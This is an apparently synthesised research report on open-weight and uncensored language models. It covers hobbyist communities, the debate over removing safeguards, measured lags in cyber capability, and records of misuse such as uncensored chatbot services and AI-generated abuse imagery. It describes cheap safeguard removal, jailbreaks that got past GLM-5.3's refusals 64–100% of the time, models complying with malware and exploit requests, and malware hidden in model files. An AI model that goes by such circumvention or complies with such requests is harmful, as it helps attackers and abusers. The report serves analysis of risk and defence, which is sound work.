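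Members disagreed about whether running a model at home saves money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest hosted service. Another calculated that a new Apple laptop would have to run a small model non-stop for six years to pay for itself. Only the second calculation includes the computer's price, so running a model at home is cheap mainly for people who already own the hardware. Some members saw such a computer as a way to learn. One software developer was tinkering with models to get "a leg up" before AI transformed the profession.

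Privacy matters most to people with confidential material. One member used a local model in therapy, where patients' words had to stay on the premises. But running a model at home does not guarantee privacy. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) finds that a prompt's confidentiality depends on how the software running the model copies, stores and shares it. On 4 July 2026 the researchers found 32,723 installations of one popular program that anyone on the internet could reach. Strangers had not necessarily read the owners' prompts, but many of the owners probably thought their model was private.

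Many members also explained why they or others stick with hosted models. Installing an open model could mean working through scattered code and typing commands into a terminal, which one person called a "usability nightmare". Open models were generally weaker than hosted ones, and several members said open models handled languages other than English and Chinese badly. A Finnish speaker knew of only one good open model for Finnish, and it had more than 300 billion weights. Some people used both, keeping sensitive work on a local model and asking ChatGPT for quick answers. These complaints date from January 2025 or earlier, and both the models and the installation software have improved since.

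### How shared work lowers the skill needed

The other 79 posts were about building things. Lee and colleagues found that members often shared something useful but unfinished, others pointed out what was missing, and somebody supplied it. In one case, a member published a fine-tuned chat model but did not have the computing power to train larger versions. With nobody in charge, other members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared compressed copies. In another case, members backed a new file format, GGUF, because they were tired of updates that broke their setups. GGUF packs a model into a single file for home use.

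PocketPal, an app for chatting with a model on a phone, shows how each person's work reduces what the next person has to know. Meta released Llama 3.2, whose 3-billion-weight version is small enough for a phone, in files suited to programmers. Someone in the community converted the model to GGUF at about 4 bits per weight, which shrank it to roughly 2 GB. This takes some knowledge of formats and compression, but only one person has to do it. The app's developer saw a post announcing the conversion and added the model to PocketPal's default list. Anyone with the app could then pick the model from a menu without knowing what GGUF or quantisation meant. After forum users encouraged it, the developer later published the app's source code so other programmers could build on it too.

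On a desktop computer, written guides and installers serve much the same purpose. In the posts about building things, 23 comments were requests for a tutorial, and 19 were questions about whether a model would fit on the commenter's machine or how fast it would run. Other people replied with links, settings that had worked for them and offers of help. Once someone writes a guide, others only have to follow its steps, and they no longer need to do that once someone turns the guide into an installer.

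Making a new model is still harder than running one. *When Models Meet Users*, a study of discussions on Hugging Face, finds that many people want to fine-tune models but struggle with it. Their discussions of fine-tuning are mostly about small models, which need less memory. Image generators are easier to adapt. Wagner and Cetinic point out that programs with buttons and menus let people train adapters without advanced skills.

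Uncensored models pass through the same steps. One of the commenters who asked for a tutorial wanted a guide to installing an uncensored model. 10a Labs also found 110 applications that connect uncensored models to the messaging service Telegram. People who use these applications don't need to install a model or own a computer that can run one, and they may not know which model is answering.

This convenience depends on trusting strangers' files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found only five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program at the end of GGUF files to take over Windows computers. The title overstates the harm by counting downloads as victims, since downloading a file does not mean the hidden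 program ran. Some forum members worried that the danger would grow if governments restricted open models, because people would then get them from less trustworthy places than Hugging Face.

### The case for uncensored models, and the replies

Many people who want uncensored models say ordinary ones refuse too many requests. Forum members called the safety filters on hosted models paternalistic, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, which some defended as a safer alternative to pornography. Seven of the 42 comments on role-play were critical, mostly because the writing was poor. Some members also claimed that blocking sexual content makes a model reason worse, but the quoted comments include no measurements.

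Security work is another reason to use models without safeguards. In the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, says these models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, says police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Security researchers also need to study malicious code, and a model that refuses to discuss it gives them little help.

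Others argue from principle that owners should decide what their computers do. A well-known producer of uncensored models wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want," in a post that 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI* quotes. The post compares the computer to a toaster, a car and a lighter. The developer of the automated uncensoring tool that appeared in late 2025 gave NPR a more political argument, saying that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good. The developer also told Stokel-Walker that removing safeguards merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

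Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to handing the result to everyone. When a skilled person alters a model for private use, only that person has the unrestricted version. Uploading it gives it to thousands of people who might never have managed the change or bothered to try. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, similarly complains that near-frontier abilities are now available to anyone, whatever their intentions.

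How much this matters depends on how hard the safeguards are to remove. When removing them took specialist knowledge, most people who downloaded an altered copy could not have made it themselves. WYSU reports that removal can now take a few minutes, and Schwartz says a laptop costing about $400 is enough. For small models, taking down altered copies would therefore stop fewer people than it once would have. But the tool has this effect only because its developer also gave it to everyone, so Woodward's objection applies to the tool as much as to the models. The objection is also weakened less for large models, because altering one generally takes more memory than running a compressed copy.

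*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary of Stokel-Walker's article, reports the tool developer's claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The summary gives no figures to support this, and the little evidence available suggests a wider mix of uses. Forum members talk about fiction and role-play, and general chatbots are the largest group of applications in the 10a Labs census. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

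In WYSU's report, Hunter worries most about models that encourage people, and describes seeing some altered models respond to bomb-making with cheerful enthusiasm. An isolated person might take that as support. This is one researcher's account, and it does not show how often models respond this way or whether it changes what people do. But if Hunter is right, the tool's developer leaves out part of the danger when he compares an uncensored model to a search engine.

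Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how a small part of a model's internal workings can control its refusals, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no limits, so that users could customise a model without removing all its safeguards. This would address the complaint about needless refusals and help horror writers, but it would not satisfy people who object to anyone else setting limits on their computers.

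On the forum, many people saw little point in restrictions because criminals would find other means. Lee and colleagues write that academics' worry about irreversible release does not resonate with the community. But they counted 14 comments that treated the risks of AI as high and 14 that treated them as low. Their example of a high-risk comment is about companies selling artificial companions to lonely people, so members who worry about AI may not be worried about open weights.

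### Students, and people who don't post

The best-documented students who adapt models are the university teams who made Alpaca and Vicuna in 2023. Students also redistribute models. 10a Labs describes the owner of the third-largest account for compressed uncensored models as a student developer, though most of that account's output is ordinary models.

Much less is known about other students. A university course can easily include a fine-tuning exercise, since a small adapter costs little to train, but nobody seems to have counted how many models in public repositories began as coursework. Many producers have published only one uncensored model. Some of them may be students trying out a technique, but their uploads would look the same as anyone else's. School pupils who use finished deepfake apps are a different group, because they don't have to alter a model.

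No published survey or interview study seems to separate students from other hobbyists. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It covers 14 open language model projects and reports that people took part to learn skills, gain peer recognition and advance their careers, among other reasons. Those motives would suit students, but organised projects may attract different people from those who alter models alone at home. On r/LocalLLaMA, 99% of users had no label beside their name that might show their background. Lee and colleagues could say only that Reddit's users tend to be younger and more often male than the general population.

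Forum posts also leave out people who read without writing. Someone who installs PocketPal and is happy with it has little reason to post, so people with problems, strong opinions or something to show are probably over-represented. Lee and colleagues excluded deleted and removed posts to respect users' privacy, which may also have excluded some posts that moderators found unacceptable. Private groups are not covered, and people planning something illegal have good reason to prefer them.

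Home use is even harder to track, because a model can run offline and its developer never sees the requests. Forum members described their own uses, and nobody could verify their accounts. The collection also ends ten months before the automated uncensoring tool came out, so it includes nothing from people who used that tool to alter their first model.

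## Tests of what downloaded models can do, and how soon they catch up

Removing a model's safeguards only unlocks abilities the model already has, so the danger from an altered copy depends largely on how capable the original was. By the latest estimates, the best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models (those with secret weights) did three to seven months earlier, a delay called the capability lag. The lag is longer for models that fit on a home computer, up to a year when researchers last measured it in August 2025.

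### How researchers measure the lag

The usual method is to give open and closed models the same tests and find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model. The lag is the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to a general index of AI performance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

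A lag measured up to the present grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the model it was compared with had changed.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in early 2026 open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its own general index. The best closed models were therefore gaining about 2 points a month. If they had been gaining 4 points a month, the same 8-point gap would have been a lag of only two months. So the lag can shrink because closed models are improving faster, even if open models are no closer to them in ability.

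On general indexes, open-weight models have stayed months behind the leading models, and the gap has not clearly narrowed. Raschka calculates that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, an American model published in December 2026, was 175 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

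### Hacking tests by two governments

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in these abilities, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

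The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, ranging from novice level to work that normally takes ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a model must carry out a 32-step attack by itself. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

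AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The simulated network also had no defenders to notice the attack.

A follow-up, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

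The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it equal to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about four months in hacking and six months overall.

CAISI's method comes from the design of school and psychological tests. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

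p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Software then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. For overall ability, those results came from 35 models and 15 sets of tests. On CAISI's chart scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it ten times out of eleven, or about 91% of the time.

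In October 2026 a third group, Epoch AI, estimated a slightly longer lag for hacking, of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). By then the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

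| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
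| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

The figures differ partly because AISI and Epoch AI count to different dates. AISI counts to the open-weight model's release, while Epoch AI counted to the date of its analysis in mid-October. If Epoch AI had counted to late August, when Z.AI had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights, its figure would be about five months, well inside AISI's range.

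The choice of tests probably matters more. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on three sets of school mathematics problems, about the same as the best closed models. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected users. If an index contains many tests on which every good model scores close to 100%, the models' overall scores will be similar and the lag will look short.

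Developers can also train for well-known public tests, on purpose or by accident. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its private test. PortBench is also harder than the public tests, so the low score does not prove that Z.AI trained for them. But Epoch AI saw something similar when it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which closed models handled best.

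Raschka's figure of three months is therefore probably too short for practical work. For hacking, a lag of four to seven months is better supported, because three organisations reached similar figures with different tests. However, they mostly tested models from one company, and AISI warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking.

### How long before it runs at home

None of these leading models fits on an ordinary home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre GPUs, even with the weights compressed to 8 bits. Published sizes for GLM-5.3 conflict. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 shares a base of 700 billion weights with GLM-5.2, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives it 320 billion. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take up 350 GB or 160 GB. Both are far too large for a gaming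 card with 24 GB of memory, though the smaller would fit on some very expensive desktop machines.

According to the most recent estimate Epoch AI lists for home hardware, from August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer GPU trailed the best models of any kind by a year or less. If that still holds, and if it applies to hacking, home computers would be able to run models with hacking abilities like those of the best closed models of April 2026 by about spring 2027. Both assumptions are uncertain, because the estimate is more than a year old and covered general performance, and small models may do worse at long attacks.

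People without the hardware can rent it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers, which anybody with enough money can do. Using the developer's own hosted service is cheaper still. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with $85 for the Claude models they were tested against. The lag for home hardware therefore matters most to people who want to run a model privately or without leaving a trace with a cloud company.

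### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 90% of the set. If it refuses easy and hard questions equally often, a user gets correct answers to about 6%. Without refusals, the user gets 60%, so the gap is 54 percentage points. For a weaker model that could answer only 10%, removing the same safeguards would raise the figure from 1% to 10%, a gap of 9 points.

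In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much more dangerous ability open-weight models show once their safeguards are removed. They used Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, in sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion weights. After removing the safeguards by several methods, they tested the models' biochemical and hacking abilities, how often they refused, and whether they still wrote coherently. The gap grew with model size, because larger models had more dangerous ability for the safeguards to hold back. Within a generation of models, removing the safeguards from one that runs on a laptop therefore releases less dangerous ability than removing them from one that needs a server. Both families are now old, and newer small models may be more capable than the larger ones in this study.

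A small safety gap can also mean that the safeguards were weak to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI gave it, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. Removing refusals would therefore add little to its usefulness for building exploits. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model's refusals seem to depend heavily on whether a request sounds malicious, which probably explains SaferAI's result.

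CAISI did not test any version with its built-in safeguards removed, and describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in September 2026. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the figures:

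| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 (14%) |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the second test, so Anthropic interprets GLM-5.3's result as crossing a threshold. The difference between zero and four tasks in a hundred suggests an advance, but it is weak evidence of how large that advance is.

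CAISI also uses the first test but gives credit for partial progress, so its much higher scores can't be compared with Anthropic's 12%, which counts only complete exploits. In CAISI's scoring, GLM-5.2 got 21% and Mythos Preview got 57%. Kimi K3 later got 32%.

Anthropic also had a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day. Vonk reports that, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This was a single trial, run by an expert on a private copy of the browser.

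In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. That is far more than the laptop needed for a small model, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in these results, but others have reached similar conclusions. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking that September. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety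 Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Compliance and competence

Even if GLM-5.3 never refused, not every attempt would succeed. In Anthropic's first test, 88% of the model's attempts produced no complete exploit. Compliance rates, such as Sokhansanj's for altered models, do not count such failures. CAISI states that its biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model could score well by confidently giving wrong instructions.

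CAISI found that well-known jailbreaks, or trick prompts, often made GLM-5.2's answers worse by reducing the amount of relevant detail. A count of successful jailbreaks would not show this drop in quality.

Capability scores can also mislead, because a test may cover only part of the work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known security flaws. The same model built complete browser exploits in 12% of attempts. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, 759 crashes yielded only nine that were confirmed by hand, so someone without the skill to check them would have been left with hundreds of false leads.

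Fine-tuning can add ability as well as remove refusals, for instance by letting a model practise a task and learn from what works. Axios reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments. According to noze, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from further training.

Z.AI did this with a company's computing power and staff, so the result does not show that a hobbyist with one graphics card could do the same. Hobbyists still benefit once the company publishes the weights. A fine-tune trained on a few thousand example answers may mainly change a model's style or willingness to answer. Finding out whether it added ability requires comparing it with its base model on tasks with checkable results.

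### Does the lag give defenders time?

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Closed models reach a new level of hacking ability first, and their developers share them with defenders, who can find and fix flaws before anyone can download a comparable model without safeguards. For this to work, defenders need early access, the lag has to be long enough and fairly predictable, and the fixes have to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws.

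Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave defenders at trusted organisations early access. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. However, those vulnerabilities still had to be fixed, and organisations outside the programme had no such help.

The length of the lag was also fairly predictable. In July, AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag could not show whether open-weight models would match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. Counting from April, that lag gives a range of August to November. GLM-5.3 came out in August, at the early end of the range, and performed about as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, though it scored 5 points lower on Epoch AI's index.

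Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models are now so close to closed ones that restricting the latter no longer matters much. That seems too strong, since the restriction gave defenders several months to find thousands of flaws. But this is a one-time head start, and when it ends, defenders must fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

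Defenders may struggle to keep up. In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that the people who respond to attacks were under strain, and reads the strain as a sign that the system was working. It could equally mean that defenders were running out of capacity. The disclosures alone do not show how many attackers were using open-weight models.

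The argument's weakest assumption is that fixes arrive in time. When developers publish the code for a fix, they also reveal where the flaw was, often before users receive the update. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In an isolated test environment, the model used published fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. It could not do the same with Chrome.

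Each new fix gives attackers something new to study, so several months' warning does not close this kind of gap. Firefox's makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Bogaart and colleagues point out that phone operating systems and router software have the same weakness.

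## Records of misuse

Capability tests show what a model could do for a criminal, while evidence of what people have done with models comes from researchers who trace services, from police and helplines, and from users who describe their own activities. This evidence shows that people use open models, including altered ones, to make sexual content, some of it illegal. There is much less evidence of their use for hacking, fraud and terrorism, and in most criminal cases nobody has publicly established which model the offender used.

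The remedy depends on whether the misused model was hosted or downloaded. A provider can stop someone who tricks a hosted model by closing their account, but making published weights harder to alter could affect only downloaded models.

### Services that run on uncensored models

In August 2025, Lin and colleagues published a study that systematically tried to identify the models behind online services. They collected 853 web applications that advertised uncensored AI and kept 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text generation. They examined settings pages, users' online discussions and network traffic, but could identify models for only 65 of the 188. Of those 65, 52 offered at least one uncensored model, and the evidence for 30 of those 52 came from network traffic.

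This is good evidence that a service offers a particular model, but it does not show which model wrote a particular answer. Most of the 52 services offered several models, and 71% also offered ordinary or closed ones. Lin and colleagues' list includes ordinary base models, so a service can be among the 52 without using an altered model.

The researchers classed 43 of the web services as malicious. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 8 offered erotic or similarly unsafe stories, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some services in more than one group. The 14 applications from GitHub bring the total to 57. The paper's abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications", but that is accurate only if it counts all 281 applications found to use uncensored models, and the researchers did not class most of those as malicious.

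Even 57 is too high a count of criminal services, because some offer erotic role-play with a chatbot, which is legal for adults in many countries. Only the ten hacking services clearly fit the usual meaning of cybercrime. The categories describe what each service offers, and the study does not trace any attack or victim to a service. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware, compared with 30% for ordinary models.

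One role-play service, with more than 14,000 active users, is better documented. It ran two uncensored open models under new names that hid their origin, but the researchers identified them from users' discussions. The service had reportedly hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. Its rules prohibited such scenarios and it had begun to remove them, but some users posted disguised versions. Subscriptions cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and users of 183 accounts said they had paid. The more expensive subscriptions included closed models such as GPT-4, so it is uncertain which model produced any given conversation.

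Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums, narrowing 16,106 listings to 32 that referred to uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications. Some sellers said their chatbots ran on an early open base model, which had no refusal training to remove. In the other twelve listings, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale, much as skilled members of hobbyist forums do the hard part for beginners.

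### Individual cases and the models behind them

In early 2025 police made dozens of arrests connected to an international online community devoted to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the community had hundreds of members but does not identify the models they used.

WYSU's report describes several less certain cases. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, recorded a claim by someone in a pro-ISIS chat room to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another recommended a program that removes them. The report does not say whether the first user took the advice or made any calls.

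| Case | Model | Basis for identifying it |
|---|---|---|
| 52 web services | Uncensored open models, often offered alongside others | Network traffic, settings pages and users' discussions |
| Role-play service with 14,000 users | Uncensored open models, plus closed models for some subscribers | Users' discussions |
| Chatbots sold on criminal forums | Unaltered open base model in some cases | Sellers' claims |
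| Abuse-image community, arrests in 2025 | Unknown | None reported |
| Explosives research in a pro-ISIS chat room | Probably an altered open model | The user's claim to have used an "uncensored" AI |
| Request for help with scam calls | Unknown, and possibly none | A forum discussion |
| Pornography that users of X said they had made | Altered open models | The users' claims |
| Planning of mass violence and making of abuse images with popular chatbots | Hosted models, with the method of getting past safeguards not stated | WYSU's report |

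Identifying the model used is most reliable for services, which leave traces on the internet, and least reliable for individual crimes. When someone runs a model offline, evidence may appear only if police seize the computer and a court publishes what they found. Hosts can search their own records and report abuse. Known cases may therefore over-represent hosted models, and a shortage of confirmed cases involving altered models does not show that such cases are rare.

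An "uncensored" chatbot may also be a website running an open model, a hosted model with permissive instructions, or a product falsely advertised as uncensored. The user's description alone is not enough to tell these apart.

Much of the discussion of AI-enabled terrorism concerns what could happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. Its nine predictions about how the first such attack may occur cannot be counted as cases of misuse.

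### How developers' choices affect sexual deepfakes

People could make fake sexual images long before modern image generators, but the earlier methods either took skill to use convincingly or gave inconsistent results. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers' decisions in 2022 largely determined which generators people would misuse to make such images.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted model in April 2022. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the generated images, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make such images of particular individuals.

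Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion four months later. The training data contained a substantial amount of pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The model came with a filter for explicit images, which anyone who downloaded it could switch off. Other people soon released software for adapting it to depict a particular person, versions trained on sexual images, and programs that needed little technical skill to use. Kamachee and colleagues cite a security company's estimate that online threads about making sexual deepfakes of private individuals increased by 400% between 2022 and 2023. They also cite a count of 24 million visitors in September 2023 to 34 websites offering to make such images.

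The timing supports their argument, but the comparison can't separate the effect of filtering training data from the effect of a host monitoring its users, because DALL-E 2 had both and Stable Diffusion had neither. If filtering made most of the difference, a developer could publish weights with much less risk of this kind, but filtering alone would help less if monitoring mattered more.

Video models allow a somewhat better comparison, because Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular families that are all open-weight. In October 2025 they searched for the families' names on three general and three sexually explicit Reddit forums. Two families accounted for 86% of the results on the explicit forums, compared with 40% on the general ones. On Civitai and a site that archives its content, one family accounted for 62% of the explicit models and 41% of the non-explicit ones. Another accounted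 for almost 14% of the non-explicit models but less than 1% of the explicit ones.

These differences suggest that how much a model is used for sexual content depends on more than whether people can download it. Training data and safeguards are plausible reasons, but so are image quality, speed and how easily people can adapt the model. General popularity matters too. The model family that accounted for 94% of explicit videos on Civitai also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos there.

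The researchers counted all sexually explicit material and assumed that models popular for making it are also popular for making non-consensual intimate imagery. This assumption is reasonable because a model must be able to produce sexual images to be used for this kind of abuse. But the shares do not measure how many videos show a real person who did not consent. The roughly 34,000 adapters for real people's likenesses on Civitai are more direct evidence that people wanted to depict particular individuals, though not all of those adapters were for sexual images.

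Many people who make these images never run a model themselves. They upload a photograph to a website or app, and its owner runs an adapted open model for them. A case that looks like misuse of a hosted service may therefore depend on an open model that someone else adapted.

### Child sexual abuse material

In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as such material. That was 40% more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

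The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026). It placed 65% of them in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of abuse videos made without AI (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

Images and videos together rose by only 14% in 2025, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies a total of about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all still images. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell to about 4,500 in 2025 while videos multiplied. The 40% increase in 2026 is measured from that lower number, but 6,310 images in six months is still a much faster rate than in either earlier year.

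The IWF's published figures count the images its analysts found and assessed. They depend on where the analysts looked and what people reported, and they miss images that offenders keep or exchange privately. They also don't attribute images to particular models, so they can't show what share came from altered open models. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a few open-weight models were mainly responsible. Their history of image generators supports this, but the IWF's totals can't confirm or refute it.

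In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. It received more than 400,000 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). These numbers are a poor measure of how many abuse images exist, because a report does not correspond to a single victim or image, and many reports leave AI's role unclear. Some earlier reports concerned other forms of exploitation, such as guides to grooming children. Changes in how companies report could explain part of the increase.

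Children also report sexual images of themselves that they believe someone has faked. Report Remove, a British service for people under 18, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The figures cover every kind of image editing, and the model is unknown even where AI was involved. They also include only children who knew about the service and felt able to use it, so finding out how common these images are in schools would require a representative survey of pupils.

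### Comparing misuse with what was already possible

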